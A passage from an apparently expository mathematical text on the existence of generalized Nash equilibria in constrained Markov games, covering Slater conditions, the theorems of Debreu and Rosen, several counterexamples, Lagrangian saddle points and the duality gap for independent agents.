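It remains to check that limits of best replies are best replies. Suppose the others' policies converge, and agent $i$'s best replies converge too. The limiting reply is feasible because discounted costs vary continuously with everyone's policies. If agent $i$ had a better feasible reply in the limit, a nearly identical reply would be feasible just before the limit and better than the best reply chosen there, which is a contradiction. The strong Slater condition matters because this argument requires every feasible reply in the limit to have feasible replies close to it when the others' policies are slightly different.

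A reply that costs strictly less than the budget $b$ remains feasible when the others' policies change slightly, because its cost changes only slightly. If a reply uses the whole budget, the agent can mix in a little of a reply that costs less. Let $\rho$ be the table of a feasible reply and $\sigma$ the table of a reply that costs at most $b - \delta$. The mixture $(1-\varepsilon)\rho + \varepsilon\sigma$ then costs at most $b - \varepsilon\delta$, so the policy it defines stays within the budget when the others' policies change slightly.

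In the two-action example, suppose the first agent chooses action 2 with probability 0.8. The second agent can then choose it with probability 0.625, which uses the whole budget of 0.5. If the first agent moves to 0.82, the same reply has a cost of 0.5125, which exceeds the budget. Mixing 5% of "never choose action 2" into the reply lowers the second agent's probability to about 0.594 and the cost to about 0.487, which is within the budget (author's calculation). The second agent's set of feasible replies shrinks gradually as the first agent's probability rises.

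Normalising a table divides by the frequency of each state, which is impossible if the policy never reaches the state and unstable if the frequency is close to zero. If the game starts in every state with positive probability, every frequency is bounded away from zero. Otherwise, one can change the starting distribution slightly so that every state has positive probability, find an equilibrium, and let the change shrink to zero. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau use this method for more general games. In a finite game, the uniform margin $\delta$ ensures that the strong Slater condition still holds after a small enough change, and the argument in the previous paragraphs shows that the limit of the equilibria is an equilibrium of the original game.

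For long-run averages, the theorem also assumes irreducibility, which means that play can get from every state to every other whatever stationary policies the agents use. This assumption is again needed for continuity. Without it, a game could start in a left-hand state and move, with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, to a right-hand state that it never leaves. The long-run fraction of time on the left is then 1 if $\varepsilon = 0$, but 0 if $\varepsilon$ is positive, however small. A tiny change in one agent's policy can therefore make an average cost jump. Discounting prevents this. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the expected discounted number of steps on the left is 10 for $\varepsilon = 0$ and about 9.17 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ (author's calculation). Irreducibility excludes many natural models, including the junction, where a vehicle that has crossed does not come back.

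### When the feasible replies jump

A game can lack an equilibrium even if every agent always has a feasible reply. Suppose two agents choose action 2 with probabilities $p$ and $q$. The first agent receives a reward of 1 for choosing action 2. The second receives 1/2 if both agents choose it, −1/2 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is $q(p - 1/2)$. Only the first agent has a constraint, $pq \le b$.

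With a budget of $b = 0$, the first agent can always satisfy the constraint by choosing $p = 0$, but it can never satisfy it strictly. Any positive $q$ forces the first agent to choose $p = 0$, and the second agent then does better with $q = 0$. This frees the first agent to choose $p = 1$. The second agent then prefers $q = 1$, and the first must return to $p = 0$. No pair of probabilities is therefore an equilibrium.

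An equilibrium exists again under any small positive budget. For $b$ between 0 and 1/2, the pair $p = 1/2$, $q = 2b$ is a GNE because the first agent is at its limit and the second is indifferent. As the budget shrinks to zero, these equilibria approach $(1/2, 0)$. At that point the first agent's feasible reply set jumps from $[0, 1/2]$ to $[0,1]$, and it would rather choose $p = 1$ (author's calculation). A game can therefore have no equilibrium when no harm is allowed, even if it has one under a strict but positive limit.

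Jordan and Kamgarpour illustrate the loss of continuity with a shared constraint on two numbers between 0 and 1,

$$\left(x_1 - \tfrac12\right)\left(x_2 - \tfrac12\right) \ge 0.$$

The feasible set consists of two squares that touch at one corner, one where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both at most 1/2 and one where both are at least 1/2. If $x_1$ is below 1/2, agent 2 must choose $x_2$ between 0 and 1/2. If $x_1$ is above 1/2, agent 2 must choose $x_2$ between 1/2 and 1. If $x_1 = 1/2$, agent 2 may choose any $x_2$ between 0 and 1.

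Suppose agent 2 wants $x_2$ to be as close as possible to 0.9. Its best reply is 0.5 when $x_1$ is below 1/2 and jumps to 0.9 when $x_1$ reaches 1/2. The feasible reply set is upper semicontinuous, since limits of feasible replies are feasible, but it is not lower semicontinuous at 1/2, because no reply near 0.9 is feasible when $x_1$ is slightly smaller. The graph of best replies therefore has a gap, and the fixed-point argument fails.

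An equilibrium still exists on this set if each agent's payoff is continuous and is concave in its own choice (author's calculation). Restricting play to one square gives a game without coupling, which has an equilibrium. If that equilibrium is away from the common corner, it is also a GNE of the full game. Any extra choices an agent has in the other square lie beyond the corner, which is no better for that agent than its equilibrium choice, so by concavity the extra choices are no better either. If the only equilibrium in each square is the corner, neither agent gains by moving from it in either direction, so the corner is a GNE. The proof uses continuity, and a game without it may or may not have an equilibrium.

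### The conditions of Debreu and Rosen

With its strong Slater condition, Altman and Shwartz's theorem follows the approach of Debreu, whose theorem requires every player to have a feasible reply to whatever the others choose. The set of feasible replies must be convex and vary continuously with the others' choices. Each payoff must also be quasiconcave in the player's own strategy, meaning that for any payoff level, the strategies that achieve at least that level form a convex set. In a finite Markov game, representing strategies as occupation measures gives the required convexity, and the feasible set varies continuously because the strong Slater condition lets each player satisfy the constraints with room to spare.

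Jordan and Kamgarpour consider Debreu's requirement restrictive for safety constraints because some players may break a safety limit in a way that leaves the others no feasible response. For example, in the two-action setting, if the cost is 1 whenever at least one agent chooses action 2 and the budget is 1/4, the constraint is $(1-p)(1-q) \ge 3/4$. If the first agent chooses action 2 half the time, the expected cost is at least 1/2 whatever the second agent does, so the second agent has no feasible response.

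Rosen's theorem covers this case if the agents share the constraint, because the theorem requires a convex joint feasible set but not a feasible reply to every choice. The feasible pairs lie on or below the curve $(1-p)(1-q) = 3/4$ and form a convex set, so the game has a GNE whatever the rewards are (author's calculation). The theorem also covers the precaution game with shared constraints, because its feasible set is the square in which both levels are at least 1/2.

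Convexity helps because the players can search within one fixed set. Take a feasible joint strategy $x$, and choose the joint strategy $y$ in the feasible set $C$ that maximises

$$\sum_i u_i(y_i, x_{-i}),$$

where $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff. Each term records what player $i$ would get by moving alone from $x$ to $y_i$. The set $C$ does not depend on $x$, so it cannot jump or become empty, and Kakutani's theorem gives an $x$ that is its own maximiser. If player $i$ could gain by a feasible move from this $x$, making that move alone would increase one term of the sum and leave the others unchanged, which is impossible. So $x$ is a GNE. Rosen's paper also has a condition under which there is only one equilibrium of a special kind, which belongs with the question of how many equilibria there are.

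The two-action example with its original cost does not satisfy Rosen's assumption. The pairs $(1, 1/2)$ and $(1/2, 1)$ are both feasible under $pq \le 1/2$, but their midpoint $(3/4, 3/4)$ is not, because its cost is 9/16. When agents act independently, their probabilities multiply, and Jordan and Kamgarpour point out that even simple products of this kind give feasible sets that are not jointly convex. Rosen's theorem therefore tends not to cover a limit on collisions, which require both agents. Debreu's theorem does cover the limit in the two-action example, since either agent can always avoid a collision by choosing action 1.

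### Constraints that are concave for each agent

Jordan and Kamgarpour set out to cover games in which both classical conditions fail. Their example is the shared constraint

$$\tfrac{1}{111} \le \left(x_1 - \tfrac12\right)\left(x_2 - \tfrac12\right) \le \tfrac{1}{11},$$

again with both numbers between 0 and 1. The feasible set consists of two separate curved bands, one with both numbers below 1/2 and one with both above. It is not convex, and if one agent chooses exactly 1/2, the other has no feasible reply. Yet for a fixed choice by one agent, the constraint is linear in the other agent's choice, so the feasible replies still form an interval.

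Jordan and Kamgarpour claim that a GNE always exists in static games that satisfy the conditions below. In these games, each player chooses a strategy once, and the shared constraints have the form $c_j(x) \ge \alpha_j$. (A cost with a budget takes this form after a change of sign.) They assume that at least one joint strategy is feasible, that payoffs are continuous, and that every payoff and every $c_j$ is concave in each player's own strategy when the others' strategies are fixed. They also assume a playerwise constraint qualification, which requires that at each feasible point, every player has a direction in its own strategy space along which a small move increases every $c_j$ whose constraint holds with equality. For a single player, this is the Mangasarian-Fromovitz condition, a standard assumption in constrained optimisation. The two touching squares violate it because neither agent's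 move changes the constraint function to first order at the common corner.

Jordan and Kamgarpour cannot rely on convexity, so they use a fixed-point theorem of Eilenberg, Montgomery and Begle that applies to contractible sets, which can shrink continuously to a point without leaving themselves. A disc and a banana shape are both contractible, but a ring is not, because it has a hole. The feasible set may consist of several separate pieces, so they work inside one connected piece and shrink it one player at a time. Holding the other players' strategies fixed, they move the first player's strategy in a straight line to the centre of that player's feasible replies. The line stays feasible because these replies form a convex set. They then do the same for each remaining player, until the whole piece has shrunk to a point.

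The players also have to take turns. If they all moved to their best replies at once, the result could be infeasible, as when both agents in the two-action example switch to always choosing action 2. Jordan and Kamgarpour let one player reply, then let the next reply to the updated strategies, and so on. Each step keeps the joint strategy feasible, so a full round maps the piece into itself. To make each best reply unique and continuous, they subtract a small multiple of $\|x_i\|^2$ from player $i$'s payoff, then let the multiple go to zero at the end. If a full round returns to its starting point, no player has moved, because no other player's move could undo the change. A player also can't gain by moving to a different piece, because the straight line to any feasible reply is feasible, so the reply lies in the same piece. The argument would give an equilibrium in every piece, and so at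 least two for the pair of curved bands.

As worded, however, the theorem is not correct in general (author's calculation). In a counterexample, two players each choose an arrow from the centre of a disc of radius 1, player 1 choosing $u$ and player 2 choosing $v$. The shared constraint is $u \cdot v \ge 1/2$, so the arrows must be fairly long and point in roughly the same direction. Player 1 wants $u$ to be as close as possible to $Rv$, which is $v$ turned by 90 degrees, and has payoff $-|u - Rv|^2$. Player 2 wants $v$ to be as close as possible to $u$ and has payoff $-|v - u|^2$. All the assumptions hold, because the payoffs are concave in each player's own strategy, the constraint is linear in it, and each player can increase $u \cdot v$ by moving its arrow in the direction of the other's.

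Player 2's best reply always points in the same direction as $u$. If $|u|^2$ is at least 1/2, player 2 copies $u$. Otherwise, it scales $u$ up just enough to satisfy the constraint. In both cases, player 1 can then improve its payoff by moving $u$ slightly sideways, towards its target, without leaving the disc or breaking the constraint. No equilibrium exists, because player 1 always has such a move.

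The proof fails because the feasible set is shaped like a ring. Player 1 has a feasible reply only if $v$ has length at least 1/2. The constraint qualification does not rule this out because it does not account for the edge of the disc. When $v$ has length exactly 1/2, the only feasible $u$ has length 1, and moving $u$ in the direction that increases $u \cdot v$ takes it out of the disc.

Requiring each player's direction to stay inside its own strategy set would repair the assumption, but the repaired assumption would cover no games beyond those that satisfy the strong Slater condition. Wherever a player has a feasible reply, it could move to a strictly feasible one, which would remain feasible after any small change in the others' strategies. The set of the others' strategies that leave the player a feasible reply would then be both open and closed. Since the strategy sets are convex and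 therefore connected, this set would contain all of the others' strategies. Every player would therefore always have a strictly feasible reply, which is the strong Slater condition.

The original claim appears to be sound for two players who each choose a single number, as in the example of the two curved bands, because a connected set of numbers is an interval and has no hole. This includes one-state games with two agents and two actions each. For larger games, the theorem would need an assumption intermediate in strength between those of the two versions.

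Jordan and Kamgarpour leave Markov games for future work because payoffs and constraints there are not concave in each player's own strategy. For example, the expected cost of the vehicle on the icy road is the product of two probabilities it chooses in different states, so even one agent's feasible policies need not form a convex set. Occupation measures make the agent's own problem linear, but their conservation law includes the other agents' policies. When another agent changes its policy, the set of occupation measures available to the first agent changes, even if there is no budget.

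A finite Markov game has a generalized Nash equilibrium (GNE) when the strong Slater condition holds. Without that condition, a constrained Markov potential game still has a GNE if the constraints are shared and at least one policy is feasible, because a feasible policy that maximizes the potential is a GNE. These results include no comparable general theorem for other games in which one agent can exhaust a shared budget.

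### Infinitely many states

Positions, speeds and battery levels take a continuum of values, so many models have infinitely many states. The main steps of the finite-state argument have counterparts in these models, but continuity is much harder to obtain.

A fixed-point theorem requires a set of policies in which every sequence has a convergent subsequence. With a continuum of states, this generally requires a loose notion of convergence, based only on averages over ranges of states. Suppose the state is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the interval is divided into thin, equal strips. The first agent chooses action 2 on the odd strips and the second agent on the even ones. As the strips get thinner, each agent chooses action 2 on about half of any fixed range, so its policy converges in this loose sense to a fair coin toss in every state. If the cost is 1 when both agents choose action 2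 and 0 otherwise, every joint policy in the sequence has a cost of 0, because the agents never choose action 2 in the same state. In the limit, the two coin tosses are independent and the expected cost is 1/4. With a budget of 0.1, a sequence of feasible joint policies would thus have an infeasible limit (author's calculation). Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau note that, in general, when each agent's policy converges separately, the joint policy need not converge to the product of the individual limits.

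Additive (ARAT) games avoid it. In *Stationary Markov Nash equilibria for nonzero-sum constrained ARAT Markov games*, the same two mathematicians assume that costs, like rewards and transitions, are additive. With two players, a cost has the form

$$c(s, a_1, a_2) = c^1(s, a_1) + c^2(s, a_2).$$

No term contains a product of the players' policies, so averages are enough to determine the limit. The theorem covers very general state spaces and compact action sets, which may be infinite. It assumes that the strong Slater condition holds, that transitions have a density, and that this density, the rewards and the costs all vary continuously with the actions. Under these assumptions, there is a stationary equilibrium from which no player gains by deviating, even to a policy that depends on the whole history.

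The additive assumption excludes many of the interactions that make safety constraints coupled. A collision cost, for example, arises only when both agents act, so it cannot be written as a sum of separate terms. In the two-action example, additivity would require the costs of $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$ to have the same sum as those of $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$, but the sums are 1 and 0 (author's calculation). The theorem suits harms that add up across agents, such as emissions from several plants.

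In their 2023 paper, Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau do not assume discounting and do not generally require additivity. They study absorbing games, in which play eventually enters a set of states where all rewards and costs are zero. The expected time to reach this set must be finite under every joint policy, including policies that correlate the agents' actions. Without discounting, the junction is not absorbing, because two vehicles that always wait never get across.

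For the fixed-point argument, the game must also be uniformly absorbing. If $T$ is the time at which play enters the final set, the expected time remaining after step $n$, counted as zero if play has already ended, must shrink to zero at a common rate for all stationary joint policies:

$$\lim_{n \to \infty}\ \sup_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[\max(T - n,\, 0)\bigr] = 0.$$

Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau show that, under their other assumptions, this is exactly what makes the set of occupation measures compact, so the fixed-point theorem can apply. Discounted games are a special case because they can be modeled as games in which play moves at each step, with probability $1 - \gamma$, to an extra state where nothing more happens. The expected remaining time then shrinks at the same rate whatever the agents do.

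A uniformly absorbing game has a stationary equilibrium if it satisfies the strong Slater condition and a continuity condition on rewards, costs and transitions. Additive games satisfy the continuity condition, as do games with countably many states, whether or not they are additive. With countably many states, policies can converge separately in each state, so products of probabilities also converge. A model that records positions on a grid of any size or resolution can therefore include collision costs if it meets the remaining assumptions.

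Some restriction of this kind is unavoidable when the state space is a continuum. Levy and McLennan give an example of a discounted game with a general state space that has no stationary equilibrium even without constraints, although its rewards and transitions vary continuously with the actions. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2022), in *On Approximate and Weak Correlated Equilibria in Constrained Discounted Stochastic Games*, report that a simple adaptation of this example gives constrained games with no stationary equilibrium. Because the obstacle is already present in the unconstrained game, a condition on the budgets alone cannot remove it.

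Jaśkiewicz and Nowak instead prove that approximate equilibria exist. Under similar assumptions of continuity in the actions, a discounted game with a general state space has a stationary $\varepsilon$-equilibrium for every $\varepsilon > 0$. Their proof approximates the game by games that behave as if they had countably many states. For feasibility, they assume only that each player always has a feasible reply to the others' stationary policies, even if that reply leaves no slack in the constraints. In the game with a budget of zero, for example, it is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium for the first agent never to choose action 2 and the second to choose it with probability $2\varepsilon$. The first agent has no other feasible reply, and the second loses only $\varepsilon$ compared with its best reply (author's calculation).

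Jaśkiewicz and Nowak define an approximate equilibrium more loosely than the $\varepsilon$-GNE of Alatur and colleagues, which tolerates small errors only in the rewards. They also let the costs exceed their budgets by up to $\varepsilon$, although the deviations that define the equilibrium must respect the budgets exactly. If the budget is a firm safety limit, a designer could lower it by $\varepsilon$ before applying the theorem. Each agent would then always need a feasible reply under the lower budget, which brings back the assumption that there is room to spare under the original one.

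## Lagrange multipliers and saddle points, player by player

Checking a GNE directly from its definition means comparing each agent's policy with every other policy in its feasible reply set. With the right Lagrange multiplier for each of an agent's constraints, we can instead check a few inequalities to determine whether any feasible reply is better. Each agent has its own multipliers. A single Lagrangian for the whole game can have a duality gap, even when all the agents have the same reward.

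### The saddle-point theorem

With the others' policies $\pi_{-i}$ fixed, agent $i$ faces a CMDP. Its Lagrangian is

$$L_i(\pi_i, \lambda_i; \pi_{-i}) = V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \sum_{j \in J_i} \lambda_{ij}\,\bigl(V_{c_j}(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - b_j\bigr),$$

where $\lambda_{ij} \ge 0$ is agent $i$'s price per unit of cost $j$. The sum covers only the constraints on the agent's own list $J_i$, so an agent with player-specific constraints pays nothing for pushing another agent over its limit.

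Suppose that, given the others' policies in $\pi$, each agent has some reply that keeps all its costs strictly below budget. This is Slater's condition for each agent's own problem. Then $\pi$ is a GNE exactly when every agent $i$ has multipliers $\lambda_i^* \ge 0$ such that

$$L_i(\pi_i', \lambda_i^*; \pi_{-i}) \;\le\; L_i(\pi_i, \lambda_i^*; \pi_{-i}) \;\le\; L_i(\pi_i, \lambda_i; \pi_{-i})$$

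for every policy $\pi_i'$ of agent $i$, feasible or not, and every $\lambda_i \ge 0$. The pair $(\pi_i, \lambda_i^*)$ is then a saddle point, because the Lagrangian is at its highest in the policy and at its lowest in the multipliers.

The right-hand inequality contains two simpler conditions. If agent $i$ exceeded budget $j$, raising $\lambda_{ij}$ would eventually push the right-hand side below any given number, and the inequality would fail. The policy is therefore feasible. Setting $\lambda_i = 0$ on the right gives $\sum_j \lambda_{ij}^* (V_{c_j}(\pi) - b_j) \ge 0$. No term in this sum is positive, so every term is zero:

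$$\lambda_{ij}^*\,\bigl(V_{c_j}(\pi) - b_j\bigr) = 0 \quad \text{for every } j \in J_i.$$

By complementary slackness, a constraint's multiplier is zero whenever the agents leave some of its budget unused.

A saddle point for each agent implies a GNE. For any feasible reply $\pi_i'$,

$$V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \le L_i(\pi_i', \lambda_i^*; \pi_{-i}) \le L_i(\pi_i, \lambda_i^*; \pi_{-i}) = V_i(\pi).$$

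The first step holds because unused budget can only improve a feasible policy's value in the Lagrangian. The second is the left-hand saddle inequality, and the last follows from complementary slackness. This direction requires neither Slater's condition nor Markov structure, so it also applies to games with infinitely many states.

The converse relies on strong duality. If $\pi$ is a GNE, then $\pi_i$ solves agent $i$'s CMDP, which has no duality gap under Slater's condition, as Paternain and colleagues proved. So for some $\lambda_i^*$, the maximum of $L_i(\cdot, \lambda_i^*; \pi_{-i})$ is $V_i(\pi)$. Since $\pi_i$ is feasible, its Lagrangian value is at least $V_i(\pi)$ at any nonnegative multipliers. At $\lambda_i^*$ it therefore equals $V_i(\pi)$, so $\pi_i$ attains the maximum and the left-hand inequality holds. The right-hand inequality holds because the value is no lower at any other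 nonnegative multipliers.

In a finite game, the converse needs no Slater condition, because the agent's reply problem is a linear program, and a linear program with an optimal solution always has optimal multipliers. With infinitely many actions, the multipliers can fail to exist. Suppose an agent picks a number $x$ between −1 and 1 and receives reward $x$, subject to the constraint $x^2 \le 0$. The agent must choose $x = 0$, where the Lagrangian $x - \lambda x^2$ is zero. But for every $\lambda$ the Lagrangian is positive for small positive $x$, so no multiplier makes $x = 0$ the best choice (author's calculation).

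Slater's condition does give a finite game a limit on the size of the multipliers. Let $\sigma_i$ be a reply that keeps every cost at least $\delta$ below its budget. Putting $\sigma_i$ into the left-hand inequality gives

$$\sum_{j \in J_i} \lambda_{ij}^* \le \frac{V_i(\pi) - V_i(\sigma_i, \pi_{-i})}{\delta}.$$

Under the strong Slater condition, the same $\delta$ works for all policies of the other agents, so one bound covers the multipliers of every equilibrium. Without this condition, the multipliers that support an agent's best replies can grow without limit. Consider the zero-budget game with no equilibrium from the previous section, where the first and second agents choose action 2 with probabilities $p$ and $q$. The first agent earns 1 for action 2 and must keep $pq \le 0$. When $q$ is small but positive, the multiplier must be at least $1/q$ to deter the first agent from choosing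 action 2 (author's calculation).

In the two-action example with a shared constraint, the first agent's Lagrangian is

$$L_1 = 3 - q + \tfrac{\lambda_1}{2} + p\,(3q - 1 - \lambda_1 q).$$

At $p = q = 1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.707$, the first agent uses both actions, so the bracket must be zero. This gives $\lambda_1 = 3 - 1/q = 3 - \sqrt2 \approx 1.586$. The pair uses the whole budget, so complementary slackness holds. By symmetry, the same multiplier works for the second agent, so the pair is a GNE. At $p = q = 0.6$, the cost is 0.36, which is below the budget, so complementary slackness forces the multiplier to zero. The bracket is then 0.8, and the first agent would do better with a larger $p$, so this pair is not a GNE (author's calculation).

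Agents that share a constraint can have different multipliers for it. At the junction, where vehicle 1 goes with probability about 0.12 and vehicle 2 with probability 1/2, the multiplier on the near-miss budget is 0.364 for vehicle 1 and about 3.96 for vehicle 2 (author's calculation).

### The Lagrangian game

Together, the left-hand inequalities describe an ordinary Nash equilibrium of an unconstrained game in which agent $i$'s reward is $r_i - \sum_j \lambda_{ij} c_j$. The budget terms $\lambda_{ij} b_j$ are constants, so they don't affect anyone's choice. *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games* (Das, Paternain and colleagues, 2025) calls this unconstrained game the Lagrangian game. Where each agent has its own coupled constraints, *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Locally Constrained Markov Games* gives each agent its own multipliers.

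A GNE is thus a Nash equilibrium of some Lagrangian game that also satisfies the budgets and complementary slackness. An equilibrium of the Lagrangian game alone is not enough. In the two-action example with a multiplier of 1 for both agents, the Lagrangian game has three equilibria (author's calculation):

| Probabilities of action 2 | Cost | Is it a GNE? |
|---|---|---|
| $p = q = 1$ | 1 | No, it exceeds the budget |
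| $p = q = 1/2$ | 1/4 | No, either agent gains 0.25 by always choosing action 2 |
| $p = q = 0$ | 0 | Yes, but with a multiplier of 0 |

The middle row shows why complementary slackness is needed. The pair is within the budget and no agent would deviate with a multiplier of 1, but that multiplier deters the agents from using the remaining budget. In the last row, no agent would deviate even without a penalty on cost, so a multiplier of zero certifies the equilibrium.

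### Coupled linear programs

The theorem has an equivalent form that replaces the comparison with all policies by a finite list of inequalities. Write $\bar r_i$, $\bar c_{ij}$ and $P_i$ for agent $i$'s reward, its costs and its transition probabilities after averaging over the others' actions. With the others fixed, agent $i$'s best reply solves the linear program from the first section, with these averages in place of $r$, $c$ and $P$, the frequencies $\rho_i(s,a_i)$ as unknowns and one budget constraint for each $j \in J_i$. Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with one variable for each constraint of the first. Here the dual has a number $u_i(s)$ for the conservation law at each state and a multiplier $\lambda_{ij}$ for each budget:

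$$\min_{u_i,\ \lambda_i \ge 0}\ \sum_s \mu(s)\,u_i(s) + \sum_{j \in J_i} \lambda_{ij}\, b_j$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad u_i(s) \ge \bar r_i(s,a_i) - \sum_{j \in J_i} \lambda_{ij}\,\bar c_{ij}(s,a_i) + \gamma\sum_{s'} P_i(s' \mid s,a_i)\,u_i(s') \ \text{ for every } s, a_i.$$

The inequality says that $u_i(s)$ is at least the reward agent $i$ can collect from state $s$ onwards, minus its costs. The dual objective is therefore an upper bound on the reward of any feasible reply. A joint policy is a GNE exactly when every agent's frequencies and dual variables satisfy the constraints of both programs and give the two objectives the same value. The programs are coupled because the coefficients of each depend on the other agents' policies, so solving them one at a time does not in general solve them together.

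In the two-action example, the first agent's dual constraints are $u_1 \ge 3 - q$ for action 1 and $u_1 \ge 2 + 2q - \lambda_1 q$ for action 2. At $q = 0.707$ and $\lambda_1 = 1.586$, both right-hand sides equal about 2.293. The dual objective is then $2.293 + 0.793 = 3.086$, which is what the agent earns at $p = 0.707$ (author's calculation).

The unknowns in the coupled programs must include the policies as well as the frequencies, because an agent's frequencies do not determine its policy in states the joint policy never reaches. Another agent might reach such a state by deviating, and its incentive to deviate depends on what all the agents would do there.

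### Equilibria as the minima of one program

Subtracting each agent's reward from its dual objective and adding up the differences turns the coupled programs into a single minimisation problem:

$$G = \sum_i \Bigl[\sum_s \mu(s)\,u_i(s) + \sum_{j\in J_i}\lambda_{ij}\,b_j - \sum_{s,a_i}\rho_i(s,a_i)\,\bar r_i(s,a_i)\Bigr].$$

The unknowns are every agent's frequencies, policies and dual variables, subject to the constraints of each agent's two programs. Each bracket in $G$ is nonnegative because the agent's dual objective bounds its reward from above. If $G = 0$, every bracket is zero and every agent is playing a best feasible reply. The GNEs are therefore the points where $G = 0$, which are exactly the global minima of $G$ if the game has a GNE.

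Singh and Hemachandra proved this correspondence for two classes of games. One class has two players, and only player 2 influences the transitions. Player 2 has ordinary budgets on expected costs, which may depend on player 1's policy. Player 1 has what they call subscription constraints, under which it pays for planning to use an action in a state, as with a registration fee, however often the state occurs. Because player 1 cannot affect the state, its reply problem is linear in its action probabilities, so these can serve directly as its unknowns, while player 2's unknowns are frequencies. The difficulty with unreached states also disappears, since player 1 cannot reach any state that player 2's policy avoids.

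Altman and colleagues studied the other class, games with independent state processes, long-run average costs and any number of players.

If player 2's constraints in the single-controller game do not depend on player 1, the program becomes quadratic. If the game is also zero-sum, the program separates into a linear program and its dual. With coupled constraints, products of the players' variables appear in the constraints as well as the objective, so the feasible set is generally not convex.

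In 2012, Singh and Hemachandra wrote that no such program was known for general constrained stochastic games. For finite games with discounting, the program above appears to provide one if it also requires $\rho_i(s,a_i) = \pi_i(a_i \mid s) \sum_{a_i'} \rho_i(s,a_i')$, which makes each policy consistent with its frequencies. The proof is the same agent-by-agent comparison of primal and dual objectives. A drawback is that the constraints contain products of all the other agents' policies (author's calculation).

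When the dual variables are chosen to minimize $G$, it equals the sum of what each agent could gain by deviating alone. At $p = q = 1/2$ in the two-action example, each agent could gain 0.25, so the minimum is 0.5. At $p = q = 0.707$ it is zero (author's calculation). Because the problem is not convex, ordinary solvers can stop at a local minimum with $G > 0$, which is not an equilibrium.

### One Lagrangian for the whole game

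The program for $G$ still carries separate multipliers for each agent. It would be simpler to have one objective, one multiplier per constraint and one Lagrangian. Das and colleagues point out that, unless a game is fully cooperative, the agents have no joint objective to put into a Lagrangian. In a constrained Markov potential game there is a substitute, the potential $\Phi$, which satisfies

$$V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) = \Phi(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \Phi(\pi_i', \pi_{-i})$$

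for every agent and every change of that agent's policy alone. If all agents have the same reward, $\Phi$ is their common value. Alatur and colleagues use it to define, for shared constraints,

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \Phi(\pi) - \sum_j \lambda_j\,\bigl(V_{c_j}(\pi) - b_j\bigr).$$

They show that for any fixed $\lambda$, $L$ is a potential for the Lagrangian game in which every agent has the same multipliers. This makes the approach appealing, because good algorithms exist for unconstrained potential games. A saddle point of $L$, where the policy maximises $L$ over all joint product policies, would also be a GNE because it would satisfy every agent's saddle inequalities.

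Their two-action example has no such saddle point. To find the best feasible product policy, fix the cost $pq = m$. The reward is $3 - (p+q) + 3m$, and $p + q$ is smallest when $p = q = \sqrt m$, so the best reward at that cost is $3 - 2\sqrt m + 3m$. This expression falls and then rises as $m$ increases, so its maximum over the permitted range is at one of the ends. It equals 3 at $m = 0$ and $4.5 - \sqrt2$, about 3.086, at $m = 1/2$. The best product policy is therefore $p = q = 0.707$. (One line in the proof by Alatur and colleagues prints this value as 3, although they compute it correctly as 3.09 a few lines earlier.)

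For the dual, the Lagrangian is

$$L = 3 - p - q + (3 - \lambda)\,pq + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}.$$

It is linear in $p$ for fixed $q$ and linear in $q$ for fixed $p$, so some pair of deterministic actions maximises it. Both agents choosing action 1 gives $3 + \lambda/2$, both choosing action 2 gives $4 - \lambda/2$, and the two mismatched pairs give less than the first of these. Hence

$$d(\lambda) = \max\bigl(3 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\ 4 - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\bigr),$$

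which is smallest at $\lambda = 1$, where it equals 3.5. The duality gap is $\sqrt2 - 1$, or about 0.414.

At $\lambda = 1$, two joint policies maximise the Lagrangian. In one, both agents always choose action 1, which stays within the budget but earns less than the best product policy. In the other, both always choose action 2, which breaks the budget, as it did under the fixed penalty of 1 in the second section.

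A single agent can face a similar tie at the optimal multiplier, as vehicle 1 did at the junction. The agent can then mix the tied policies so that the cost equals the budget, and the mixture is optimal. Two agents acting independently cannot do this here.

### Why independent choices open a gap

The proof of strong duality for a single agent averages the occupation measures of two policies and relies on the average being the occupation measure of a third. For the two tied policies, the average puts probability 1/2 on both agents choosing action 1 and 1/2 on both choosing action 2. Independent agents never mismatch only if both always choose action 1 or both always choose action 2, so no product policy has this average as its occupation measure.

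Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, work out what this does to the linear program. Let $\nu(s,a)$ be the occupation measure over states and joint actions. To come from a product policy, $\nu$ must satisfy, for every agent $m$,

$$\nu(s, a)\,\nu(s) = \nu(s, a_m)\,\nu(s, a_{-m}),$$

where a missing action means that its frequencies have been summed. This is the usual condition for independence within each state. It multiplies unknowns together, so the feasible set is no longer the convex set of a linear program. In the two-action example, the condition reduces to $\nu_{11}\nu_{22} = \nu_{12}\nu_{21}$. Each tied policy satisfies it because both sides are zero, but for their average the left side is 1/4 and the right side is still zero (author's calculation).

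Chen and colleagues also show that when agents have a common reward, the dual value is the reward of the best correlated policy within the budget. For a fixed multiplier, the agents face an unconstrained cooperative problem, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. Deterministic policies are product policies, so allowing the agents to correlate their actions does not change $d(\lambda)$. With correlation allowed, the team is in effect a single agent whose action is the joint action, and its CMDP has no duality gap.

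The gap is positive exactly when no such optimal policy is a product policy. In the two-action example, a lottery between the two tied policies attains 3.5. Chen and colleagues give another example, with two constraints, where the gap is 3/4.

Changing the budget in the two-action example shows the same thing as a curve. If the budget is $b$, the best product policy earns 3 for $b$ up to 4/9 and $3 - 2\sqrt b + 3b$ from there to 1, while the dual value is $3 + b$ (author's calculation):

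| Budget | Best product policy | Dual value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 3 | 3.25 | 0.25 |
| 4/9 | 3 | 3.444 | 0.444 |
| 1/2 | 3.086 | 3.5 | 0.414 |
| 3/4 | 3.518 | 3.75 | 0.232 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

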